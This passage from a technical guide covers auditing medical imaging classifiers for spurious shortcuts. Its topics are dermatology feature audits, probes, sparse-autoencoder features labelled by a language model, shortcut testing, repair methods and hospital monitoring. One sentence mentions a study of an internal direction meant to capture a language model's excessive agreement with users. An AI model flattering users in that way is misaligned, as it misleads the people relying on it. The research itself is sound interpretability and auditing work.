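The classifiers used many of the features that dermatologists use, along with others that have little or nothing to do with melanoma.

| Feature | Effect on the prediction | Medical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant for nearly all classifiers | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Sound |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Sound |
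| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, most clearly for the competition model | Sound |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varies between classifiers | Debatable, since they may reflect sun damage |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes the opposite on ordinary photographs | Doubtful, though it may indicate the part of the body |
| Pinker surroundings | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | Unsound, probably lighting or colour balance |
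| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant on ordinary photographs | Worrying, since it may reflect skin tone or lighting |

A classifier can also use a medically relevant feature in the wrong direction. ModelDerm treated darker lesions as less suspicious on dermoscopic images, a type of image that was not in its training data. It missed one melanoma that, judging by altered versions of the image, it might have recognised if the lesion had been lighter.

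The team could test the pink tint directly, because software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the dermatologists' answers. The largest average change was 0.17. The team did not report how many diagnoses this would have changed, so the clinical importance of the effect is uncertain.

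The researchers were less successful with the darker surrounding skin. They changed the brightness of the images in three ways to separate lighting from skin tone, but the results depended on the method. The audit therefore identified a possible cause of unequal performance on darker skin but could not confirm it. Most of the other features have no direct test of this kind, because no existing tool can reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing the rest of the mole.

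### Probes and combined tests

Other methods examine the numbers that the network computes between the image and the final score. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute, such as the patient's sex, from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new patients, the model encodes the attribute, but it may not use the attribute to compute the score.

A successful probe is a reason to test for a shortcut, but it is poor evidence that one exists. Achara and colleagues trained a probe on the effusion model that had learned from the heavily biased data, and it identified the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.924. For the same type of network trained on balanced data, the AUC was 0.909, although the balanced model did much better in its worst-performing group. With another type of network the difference was larger, 0.877 against 0.758, but even the balanced model clearly encoded sex.

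ShortKit-ML, free software that Cajas and colleagues released in 2026, combines probes with other tests in the hope that several will be more reliable than one. It contains 20 methods, and the researchers evaluated 13 that need only a model's internal values and labels for the diagnosis and the attribute. Some look for clusters of patients with the same attribute, for example, and others compare error rates between groups. The software counts how many methods flag a possible problem.

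Tests on artificial data showed why counting is necessary. Three of the methods raised an alarm every time, even when the data contained no shortcut at all. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree eliminated these false alarms and still caught shortcuts of moderate strength, though it missed weak ones. (The thirteenth method needs two attributes at once, so the researchers left it out of this test.)

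The results for real chest X-rays are less convincing than they first appear. On MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, five or six of the 13 methods detected sex in each of four networks, and five detected race. Without the three methods that always raise an alarm, the counts fall to two or three out of ten for sex and two for race. A fourth method, which analyses frequencies, also gave only false alarms on artificial data with 512 values per image, and one of the networks, RAD-DINO, produces 768. If that method is equally unreliable there, only one clustering method provides evidence that RAD-DINO encodes race. These counts therefore add little support for the claim, though it may well be true, since Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can predict race from medical images.

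Probes detected sex in most of the networks but never race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode race in a more scattered form that a simple probe can't detect, so a failed probe doesn't prove that an attribute is absent. Like OSCAR, the software can test only attributes that somebody has recorded. Auditors can use it mainly to check many attributes quickly and decide which deserve a behavioural test.

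### Naming internal features with a language model

A sparse autoencoder can suggest cues that nobody has recorded. A single internal value rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, because a network usually spreads each piece of information over many values and uses each value for several purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite these values as a sum of features:

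z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here z is the model's list of internal values for one part of an image. Each d is a fixed pattern of values that represents one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in this part of the image. The autoencoder has thousands of features, but only a few can have nonzero strengths in any one part of an image. This constraint tends to produce features that each respond to one kind of thing, so a person can name a feature by looking at the images where it is strongest.

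In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire used a language model to name cues. They trained a pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The classifier used the internal values of RAD-DINO, a network other researchers had already trained on X-rays.

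The sparse autoencoder had 12,288 features, at most 64 of which could be active at once. The team kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe what each feature highlighted and to score from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue instead of evidence of a collapsed lung. They gave it no labels showing which patients had drains.

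It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more, including a drain crossing the chest, the leads of a heart monitor, text printed at the top of the image, and the black strip along its bottom edge. In a second run, the team asked specifically about tubes, drains and lines, and 24 features scored 8 or more. The general question is more interesting for an audit because it turned up the drain, along with other candidates, without anyone naming it.

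To check whether these features mattered, the team retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on them. They divided patients into four groups by whether the patient had a collapsed lung and whether the patient had a drain, measured accuracy in each group, and reported the lowest figure.

| Training | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|
| Standard, on the data where drain and disease always coincide | 33.3% |
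| Standard, on data balanced for drains | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on the features that the language model selected | About 56% or higher in several versions |

This result is promising, but the task was easier than a real audit in several ways. The team used the selected features to score 600 X-rays in which drains were equally common with and without a collapsed lung, and assembling that set required drain labels. The team also used validation data with drain labels to choose the method's settings. The drain is the best-known shortcut in chest X-rays, so the language model's training data probably mentioned it. A cue found at only one hospital would be a harder test.

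The figures are also imprecise because the test set had only 100 patients, 25 in each group. An accuracy of 56% among 25 patients has a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 76%. The experiment therefore supports using a language model to list possible spurious cues, but it can't show that the repaired classifier is better than one trained on balanced data.

### Turning a suggestion into a test

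People are good at finding meaning in pictures, and searching through many features makes chance findings likely. In DeGrave's audit, the dermatologists recorded more than 40 kinds of difference in the dermoscopic images alone. The team assigned a direction to a feature if it appeared in one version more than twice as often as in the other. If an irrelevant feature differs in 12 pairs, with the direction in each due to chance, it has about a 15% probability of meeting this threshold. If it differs in 40 pairs, the probability is about 4%. The common findings, such as darker lesions, are therefore much more reliable than the rare ones. The dermatologists also did not know which version was which, so their expectations could not favour one direction.

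Descriptions from a language model need a similar safeguard, since a fluent label is easy to believe. In a separate experiment on language models, Fel and colleagues examined which words most strongly activated an internal direction meant to capture excessive agreement with the user. The patterns looked no different from those of random directions. An auditor can mix random directions in with the real features and check whether the language model describes the random ones just as confidently. A clinician should also compare a sample of the labels with the images.

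No combination of these methods guarantees a complete list of cues. DeGrave points out that his generators may rarely change the size of a mole, that objects uncommon in the collection, such as stitches, would hardly appear, and that a classifier might use patterns people have no words for. Fel and colleagues had the language model score only 120 of 12,288 features, about 1%, so they might have missed a cue that the autoencoder had spread over several weak features. The audit report should state the methods used and the number of images and features examined, so that readers don't take a short list of suspected cues as proof that the device uses no others.

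Each suspected cue then needs a behavioural test with its own pass criterion, ideally on patients not used in the search. For the printed text that the language model flagged, the auditor could cover the text on real X-rays and compare the effect with that of a control edit. For the heart monitor leads, comparing patients with and without them would be more practical, provided the two groups are about equally ill. Fel and colleagues measured accuracy only for groups with and without a drain, so nobody yet knows whether their classifier relied on the text or the leads.

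## Deciding whether a cue is harmful, and repairing the model

Once a behavioural test shows that a device's predictions depend on a cue, the auditor has to decide whether this dependence harms patients. Dependence on a chest drain or a scanner's signature almost always does, but dependence on age, sex or other patient attributes is harder to judge. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of breast cancer, which is more common in women. A model that ignored sex might diagnose it less well, but a model that relied on sex too heavily would miss it in men.

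An association that no radiologist would have listed isn't necessarily spurious. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients felt, which offered a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain.

### How a model can use age correctly or incorrectly

Suppose 10% of a hospital's older patients and 2% of its younger patients have a pleural effusion. A certain shadow on the X-ray is 50 times as likely in a patient with an effusion as in one without. Multiplying the odds of disease by 50 gives an older patient with this shadow an 85% probability of having an effusion, and a younger patient 51%. A device that flags everyone above 60% would flag only the older patient, even though it has used age correctly.

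Now suppose the developer's data contained very few young patients with effusions, so the model learned a rate of 0.2% for young patients instead of 2%. The model would give the younger patient a probability of only 9%. Its use of age is a shortcut, because the link between age and disease was much stronger in the data than it is in the hospital.

In both cases the device's sensitivity is lower for young patients, so a subgroup test alone can't distinguish them. The auditor also needs to know whether the link in the training data matches the one among the patients the device will be used on, and whether the model gives age too much weight. Even a model that uses age correctly may leave too many young patients undiagnosed, in which case the hospital may want a lower threshold.

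### Predicting race from medical images

Race is the most disputed cue. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC for identifying Black patients on chest X-rays was 0.94 to 0.99 on held-out images and about 0.96 or higher on images from other hospitals. On mammograms it was 0.81. Radiologists generally believe they can't identify race from such images at all.

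Gichoya and colleagues found no simple explanation for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered until radiologists could no longer tell that they were X-rays. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. The researchers therefore think it may be impossible to remove information about race from medical images. They recommend testing models for racial bias and designing them to equalise outcomes.

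Researchers disagree about where the information comes from. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar experiment on echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). Networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not generalize well. The paper attributes the race predictions to known confounders that differ between racial groups. Confounders might also explain some of the race prediction in X-rays. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with equal disease distributions, its AUC for race dropped to 0.75, though a smaller training set may also have contributed to the drop. The two studies used different kinds of image, so both could be right.

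Gichoya and colleagues showed that the images contain information about race by training networks to predict it. A network trained to detect a disease may not encode that information, or may encode it without using it. The experiments therefore don't show that models use their ability to recognise race in a way that produces different health outcomes, although the researchers write that models appear to do so. The researchers acknowledge that they established no new disparities and rely on earlier studies for those.

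### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues developed a way to test whether encoding an attribute makes a model unfair, by which they mean that its error rates vary with the attribute. They call it shortcut testing. In their main experiment, the disease was pleural effusion, the attribute was age, and the images were the NIH chest X-rays. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network with two outputs, one for effusion and one for the patient's age, which share the same internal values.
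2. Repeat the training while varying the influence of the age output. A positive weight pushes the network to encode age more strongly, a negative weight pushes it to discard age, and a weight of zero gives the ordinary model. The team used 25 weights with 5 random starting points each, which made 125 models.
3. Freeze each model and train a simple predictor to estimate age from its last internal layer. The average error in years measures the encoding, so a small error means that the model encodes age strongly.
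4. Measure how much each model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate change with age.
5. Discard models that diagnose poorly (here, with an AUC below 0.8) and calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness.

The average error in predicting age can vary only between 6.4 years, for a network trained solely to predict age, and 13.6 years, for guessing the average age for everyone. The ordinary effusion model encoded age weakly, with an error of 11.9 years.

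For step 4, the researchers fitted two curves relating the model's decision to age, one for patients with an effusion and one for those without. They averaged the sizes of the two slopes to get s, which is 0 if age makes no difference. Performance changes by a factor of about e^(s × Δa) over an age gap of Δa years, so an s of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade.

To check that the method detects shortcuts, the team also made two altered training sets. For the biased set, they mostly dropped older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one, which widened the age gap between the two groups. For the balanced set, they removed patients until the ages roughly matched. They then applied the method to two other tasks.

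| Task and attribute | Difference in average age | Correlation with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | About zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | Not applicable | 0.469 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

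Which sign of the correlation indicates a shortcut depends on how the researchers measured encoding. For age, they used the error in predicting age, which is larger when the model encodes age less. A negative correlation therefore means that models became fairer as they encoded age less, which indicates a shortcut. For race, they used the AUC of a race predictor, which is larger when the model encodes race more, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut.

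The results for effusion confirm that encoding alone is poor evidence of harm. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the average disparity per decade of age was 1.6% for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

The enlarged-heart result supports part of Gichoya and colleagues' concern, because the models that encoded race more strongly were less fair between Black and White patients. Some of the 125 models were fairer than the ordinary model and diagnosed just as well, so the developer could have used one of them instead. In the original effusion data, by contrast, models that encoded age less were slightly fairer but worse at diagnosis. Brown and colleagues call an attribute's effect a shortcut only if it changes fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user define "considerably".

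For acne, the models were much less sensitive in older patients, but the correlation (−0.177) was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less reliable labels. However, the correlation is so close to the one for effusion (−0.224) that the difference could easily be due to chance. The acne result is better read as inconclusive than as proof that there was no shortcut.

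Shortcut testing shows whether a shortcut is present in a training setup, but not how many patients it harms. It requires a record of the attribute for each patient and enough patients of every age to measure fairness reliably. It also requires the training data and the right to retrain the model, so a hospital that has bought a finished device can't run the test. The hospital can ask the developer for the results, or compare the device's errors between patients who differ in age but are otherwise similar.

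### Choosing what to do about a harmful shortcut

The developer can collect better data or retrain the model. A hospital can restrict the device to certain patients, warn its users, or reject it.

Collecting better data is the best remedy when the link between the cue and the disease arose from how the developer gathered the cases, for instance by taking sick and healthy patients from different hospitals. Retraining on the existing data is quicker, but it works only if the data include enough patients for whom the link doesn't hold. Coloured calibration patches appeared in some of the skin photographs but in none of those showing malignant lesions, so reweighting the images could not have taught a model that a lesion photographed with a patch can be malignant.

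Restricting the intended use makes sense if staff can recognise the excluded patients in advance and the device works well on everyone else. A radiographer can see that a hip is deformed and leave it to a human reader. But the drain detector in the invented hospital flags all 125 patients with a drain and none of the 875 without one. It doesn't separate sick from healthy patients in either group, so no restriction based on drains would make it useful.

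A warning is most useful when it includes instructions for removing the cue, such as photographing a mole before anyone draws on the skin beside it. A warning that a device is "less accurate in patients without a chest drain" is much less useful, because a doctor who sees a negative result for such a patient still can't tell whether it is wrong.

If the shortcut causes errors in the patients the device is meant to help, the hospital should reject the device, at least until the developer has repaired it. The harm also depends on how the hospital uses the output. A patient whom the device misses is no worse off than before if radiologists still read every image with full attention, but the same error can delay treatment if the device decides which images they read last or not at all.

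### Rebalancing and disentanglement

Rebalancing, the simplest repair, changes how often the model sees each combination of disease and cue during training. The developer either drops images from the common combinations or repeats images from the rare ones. For example, models trained on Brown and colleagues' balanced training set had an average AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.882 for models trained on the original data, and they were fairer.

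Disentanglement changes the model instead. The network's internal values are split into one part for the disease, z₁, and one for the cue, z₂. Training then minimises

L = L_class + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

L_class is low when the network correctly predicts both the disease and the cue, each from its own part. D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes this dependence. If the penalty works, information about the cue stays in z₂ and the disease prediction can't use it.

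In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several versions of feature disentanglement, which gives the cue a separate part of the network's internal values. They also tried adversarial training, which has no separate part for the cue and penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the cue from its internal values. In their chest X-ray experiment, the disease was pleural effusion and the cue was the patient's sex. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. They tested each model on the ordinary test images and on a set in which this link was reversed.

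| Training method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, link reversed | Sex predicted from the disease part | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
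| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

Distance correlation and mutual information are two choices for D. The fourth column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts sex from the values used to detect the disease; guessing would give 50%. Rebalancing removed most of the model's dependence on sex, but sex was still fairly easy to predict, so this is another case in which a model encodes an attribute without using it much.

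None of the methods in the table lowered the ordinary AUC, but a third version of D, maximum mean discrepancy, reduced it from 0.79 to 0.74 and hardly helped when the link was reversed. The other methods avoided a loss partly because sex and effusion were not closely linked in the test set. If a developer's own test images contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, a successful repair will usually lower the score, because the model can no longer use the cue. A lower internal score after a repair therefore does not prove that the model has become worse at recognising the disease.

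Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than rebalancing alone. Their evidence comes mainly from artificial cues. For example, they added a filter to retinal scans, and when the link between the filter and the label was reversed, the AUC was 0.74 for standard training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for the combination. Their chest X-ray results don't clearly show a benefit, since the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Developers should probably try rebalancing first because it takes little effort and gives most of the improvement.

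All these methods need a record of the cue for each training image. They helped less when the spurious correlation was weaker. With the artificial cues, the gains were small until roughly 90% or more of the images with the cue also had the disease, but some methods helped with patient sex at 70% to 85%.

### Removing a cue from a trained model

Reveal2Revise is a procedure for finding a cue and removing it from an existing model. It repeats four steps until the model passes. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* and tested it on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms.

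The first step groups images for which the model seems to reach its prediction similarly. A group may share a cue, such as a ruler beside the mole, and a person has to decide whether the cue is spurious. The second step finds the direction h in the model's internal values that best separates images with the cue from those without. Each remaining image gets a score, h · a(x), where a(x) is its list of internal values. People check the images with the highest scores, correct the labels and recalculate h. The researchers used this method to find rulers and pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed.

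The third step changes the model. The developer can continue training with a penalty that applies whenever a small shift along h would change the prediction. Alternatively, the developer can subtract the cue from the internal values each time the model runs, which needs no training:

a′(x) = a(x) − λ(x)h

Here λ(x) is the amount to remove from image x. The fourth step tests the revised model on clean images and on images with the cue added to every class.

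To measure the effect, the team added a cue to some images of one disease in each training set: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view for melanoma, a printed timestamp for digestive diseases, and extra brightness for an enlarged heart. When they added the circle to all the skin test images, the unrepaired model classified 85% of the other lesions as melanoma, up from 2%. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network before and after subtraction.

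| Images and added cue | Clean images, unrepaired | Clean images, cue subtracted from every image | Clean images, subtracted only where detected | Cue added, unrepaired | Cue added, subtracted only where detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, black circle | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Digestive tract, printed time | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Chest, brightness | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

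Subtracting the cue from every image lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 to 14 percentage points, which Pahde and colleagues call "collateral damage". The direction h is never perfectly specific to the cue, so removing it also removes some information about the disease. Subtracting the cue only from images where the model seemed to detect it avoided this drop. Continued training with a penalty worked even better, with accuracies of 0.86, 0.97 and 0.82 on clean images and similar accuracies on images with the cue.

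These are good results, but for cues the researchers added themselves, so they knew exactly which images contained them. They also found real cues, including plasters beside harmless moles, but the repair figures cover only the added ones. Real cues may be harder to separate from the disease.

### Specialist teachers and lung masks

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, describe a repair that doesn't need the cue labelled in every image. The developer trains a "teacher" network on a small part of the data that is free of the cue, then trains a "student" network on the remaining, biased images. Training penalises the student for wrong diagnoses and for differing from the teacher's predictions, both at the final output and at several points inside the network. The second penalty makes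 it harder for the student to rely on a cue that the teacher never learned.

In one experiment, the teacher had 20% of a set of chest X-rays. The researchers added a small square to every remaining X-ray that showed a pneumothorax. On test images in which the square was equally common with and without the disease, a standard model had an AUC of 0.53. The student reached 0.75, about the same as a model trained on the whole set without squares. Sensitivity was higher for patients for whom the square pointed to the right diagnosis than for those for whom it didn't, but this gap shrank from 1.00 with the standard model to 0.08 with the student. On X-rays from another hospital, the AUC was 0.55 for the standard model and 0.76 for the student.

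The method worked less well when the cue was faint noise across the whole X-ray, where the sensitivity gap fell only to 0.38. A model never trained on noisy images had a gap of 0.13. In the skin images with a square in a fixed position, the student's AUC on clean test images was 0.78, compared with 0.81 for a model trained without squares. Matching the teacher only at the final output was much less effective, leaving a gap of 0.66 for the fixed square in the chest X-rays.

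Boland and colleagues still found a substantial benefit with a teacher trained on 5% of the data, which for the skin images was 56 photographs. Those images must be free of the cue, however, which is difficult to ensure if nobody knows what the cue is. The developer should also test the teacher on its own, because if it performs as well as the student, training on the biased images has not improved performance.

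Mask supervision aims to focus a model on the relevant organ. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to distinguish the classifier's saliency maps from outlines of the lungs. They penalised the classifier whenever this network succeeded, which gradually made the maps more like the outlines. For one type of network, the share of the map outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, rose from 0.898 to 0.926. Sensitivity for COVID-19 rose from 85.0% to 93.4%, but sensitivity for other lung opacities fell from 92.6% to 89.8%.

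This is weak evidence that the method removes shortcuts. The researchers judged success by the same kind of map they had trained the model to change, and a model can produce a better map while still relying on something outside the lungs. A masking test with the lungs hidden would be more convincing. The F1 scores may also be too high because the team added altered copies of images to the smaller classes before dividing the data, so copies of one X-ray could end up in both the training and test sets. Nearly three quarters of the viral pneumonia images were such copies. A lung mask also would not stop a model from relying on a chest drain, which usually lies over the lungs.

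### Repeating the audit after a repair

Removing one cue can make a model rely more on another. Suppose staff in the invented hospital used a portable X-ray machine for 70 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung and 90 of the other 900. A model that recognised only the machine would have an AUC of 0.80, lower than the 0.875 for drains. If the developer balances the data for drains but not for machines, the portable machine may become the easiest remaining cue. Müller and Berens make the same point about COVID-19 detectors, which could use any of several cues, and the knee X-ray study also warns of it.

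A repair can also damage parts of the model that worked before. It may remove useful information, as subtraction did, or reduce sensitivity for one disease while the overall score improves, as happened with the lung masks. It may also shift the model's scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the same sensitivity. The auditor should therefore repeat the whole audit, including the tests the device passed the first time, and search again for unsuspected cues.

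The final test needs images that the developer didn't use to choose the repair. Suppose a team tries ten ineffective repairs, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Pahde and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the strength of their penalties on one set of images and reporting the results on another. If the device is on sale, the developer may need a regulator's permission to release the repaired model, unless a predetermined change control plan already covers the change.

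## Auditing after deployment

A hospital's part in auditing a device begins before deployment and continues until the hospital withdraws the device. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, divides this work into four phases: testing on the hospital's own data, staged deployment, assessment of the device's value, and surveillance.

A hypothetical hospital takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year and uses a device to detect collapsed lungs, which appear in 2% of them. An older scanner takes 10% of the images, and the hospital suspects that the device is less reliable on those. If collapsed lungs are equally common in images from every scanner, about 800 X-rays a year show one, including about 80 from the older scanner.

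### Acceptance test, silent trial and go-live

In a local acceptance test, the hospital runs the device on past images with known diagnoses and compares the results with criteria it set in advance. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, a professional standard written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, recommends using images of varying quality from several manufacturers, scanner models and protocols. Past images are also the quickest source of rare cases. Five years of archived X-rays would include about 400 collapsed lungs imaged on the older scanner, and collecting that many from new patients would take another five years.

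A hospital can switch on only some of a device's features. The Yorkshire Imaging Collaborative, a network in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), evaluated the sensitivity and specificity of each feature of a chest X-ray tool before deciding which ones to use, according to its *Annalise AI training documents*.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the device runs on live cases but the hospital hides its outputs from the staff treating the patients. Unlike a test on archived images, a silent trial can show whether the hospital's systems send the device the right examinations, how long results take to arrive, and how the device handles images from a newly installed machine. It also provides outcomes that the device could not have influenced, which are hard to obtain once the device is in clinical use.

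With 800 collapsed lungs a year, the hospital needs to run the trial for about nine weeks to collect 138 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. Only about 14 of those cases would come from the older scanner, so the trial can't replace the archive test for that subgroup.

The hospital must also decide beforehand what to do when the hidden output is right and the doctors have missed something. For example, a radiologist who isn't treating the patient could check each disagreement the same day and alert the ward if necessary. The trial record should note each alert, because the patient's outcome after that is no longer independent of the device.

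At go-live, the hospital can switch the device on for a few users first. The College's standard asks practices to record the device's version, intended use and test results, and to log when users accept, reject or override an output. Two further records make later investigations much easier:

- The device's scores on a few hundred local reference images, so that staff can run the same images again and see whether the device itself has changed.
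- The suspected cues for each examination, such as the scanner, the direction of the beam and whether the patient had a drain.

### Monitoring inputs, outputs and outcomes

| What the hospital monitors | Speed | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image appearance, scanner settings and patients' ages | Days to weeks | Low once the software works, since it needs no diagnoses | Can't show whether errors have increased; raises alarms for harmless changes |
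| Outputs, such as average scores and the share of patients flagged | Days to weeks | Lowest, since the hospital only counts its own logs | Can't distinguish more disease from more false alarms; opposite errors can cancel out |
| Confirmed outcomes, such as later scans and diagnoses | Months to years | Highest, since someone must establish each diagnosis | Disease that nobody finds; effects of treatment; small subgroups |

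A speaker quoted in the European Medical Journal's *Ethical AI in Radiology* would also monitor technical measures, such as uptime and response speed, as well as efficiency and user experience. She warned that customer surveys are no substitute for structured monitoring.

Researchers developed ways to monitor the inputs and outputs of imaging models because confirmed diagnoses arrive late or never. *CheXstray* (2022) combined scanner data, image appearance and output scores into one measure that broadly tracked a chest X-ray model's performance. The same team's follow-up, *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), calls such automated monitoring a promising way around the limits of measuring performance directly, but later experiments give reasons for caution.

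Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital system, taken between 2016 and 2020, and a model that checked for 14 findings. The arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 gave them a real change in patients to study. The model's average AUC stayed about the same through the first wave, but a statistical test comparing images and model outputs from different periods raised an alarm after a delay.

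The experiment shows that monitoring inputs and outputs can detect a change in patients that doesn't affect the AUC. The researchers found no loss of performance, so the experiment can't show whether such monitoring would detect one. The steady AUC is only weak evidence that the model still performed well, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports.

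Kore and colleagues also created artificial changes by adding more patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in inpatients or in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. A hospital could therefore miss a change that mainly affects older people. With 4,000 images, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it missed even the largest increase. A hospital that takes 40,000 X-rays a year would need about five weeks to collect 4,000.

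Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, compared alarms with measured losses. They altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them, and ran two existing networks on every version. A test on the networks' internal values raised an alarm for 97% of the combinations of network and alteration, and a test on their outputs did so for 52%.

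A test on a network's internal values can raise an alarm even when no diagnosis could change, so its higher figure doesn't make it the better warning. In a control experiment, the researchers shifted the internal values in a direction that the network's last layer ignores, which left every output the same. The test on internal values still raised an alarm all six times, while the test on outputs raised none.

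The best signal depended on the kind of loss being predicted. The average shift in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much less accurate those probabilities would become. A measure based on internal values best predicted the fall in AUC, for which the average probability shift was a worse guide than assuming the average fall every time. The alterations were artificial, and the two networks had AUCs of only 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum the researchers had set. In a further test with two networks with AUCs of about 0.77, measures based on internal values again raised alarms when no output had changed.

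An alarm from inputs or outputs is therefore a reason to measure performance, but only confirmed outcomes can show whether performance has fallen. Badea and colleagues suggest that a change in the model's internal values justifies checking how staff take and process the images, while a signal linked to worse predictions may justify human review or a return to an earlier version of the model.

### Why a stable shortcut raises no alarm

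All these methods are designed to detect change, but a shortcut that works the same way every month produces no change. The table below gives the drain detector's results per 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. The first column shows the results before doctors start to X-ray patients earlier. The second shows the results afterward, when the number of collapsed lungs with a drain has fallen from 80 to 40. In the last column, the hospital has also opened a surgical ward, which adds drains to 40 patients without a collapsed lung.

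| | At first | Earlier X-rays | Earlier X-rays and new ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a drain | 125 | 85 | 125 |
| Patients flagged | 125 | 85 | 125 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Sensitivity with a drain | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity without a drain | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Inputs, outputs and overall sensitivity all stay steady until something changes. When doctors start to X-ray patients earlier, the number of patients flagged falls by a third, which managers could easily mistake for a fall in illness. Once the new ward is open as well, the number flagged returns to 125 and even a count of drains would look normal, although the device now misses 60 patients instead of 20.

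The last row shows the fault from the start. A hospital should therefore track errors separately for patients with and without each cue. Some cues are easy to record automatically, since the scanner's name is in the image file and the time a drain was inserted is usually in the patient's notes. For others, such as side markers, staff can label a sample of images each quarter.

Each report should also give the share of diseased patients who have the cue. If that share falls from 80% to 40%, a device that relies on the cue will miss more diseased patients. The hospital can calculate the share without the device's outputs, so it can track it even when it has too few cases to measure sensitivity in each group. The hospital should repeat the acceptance test whenever it replaces a scanner, changes a protocol or begins to treat a different group of patients.

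To find cues that nobody has listed, the hospital depends on reviews of individual errors and on searches by a developer or outside auditor who has access to the model.

### How long it takes to detect a problem

Suppose the hospital wants to measure sensitivity on the older scanner to within 5 percentage points, which takes 138 patients with a collapsed lung. With a prevalence of 2% and a subgroup of 10%, the number of examinations needed is

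138 / (0.02 × 0.10) = 69,000

At 40,000 examinations a year, that is about 21 months. If the scanner changes halfway through, the hospital has to start again.

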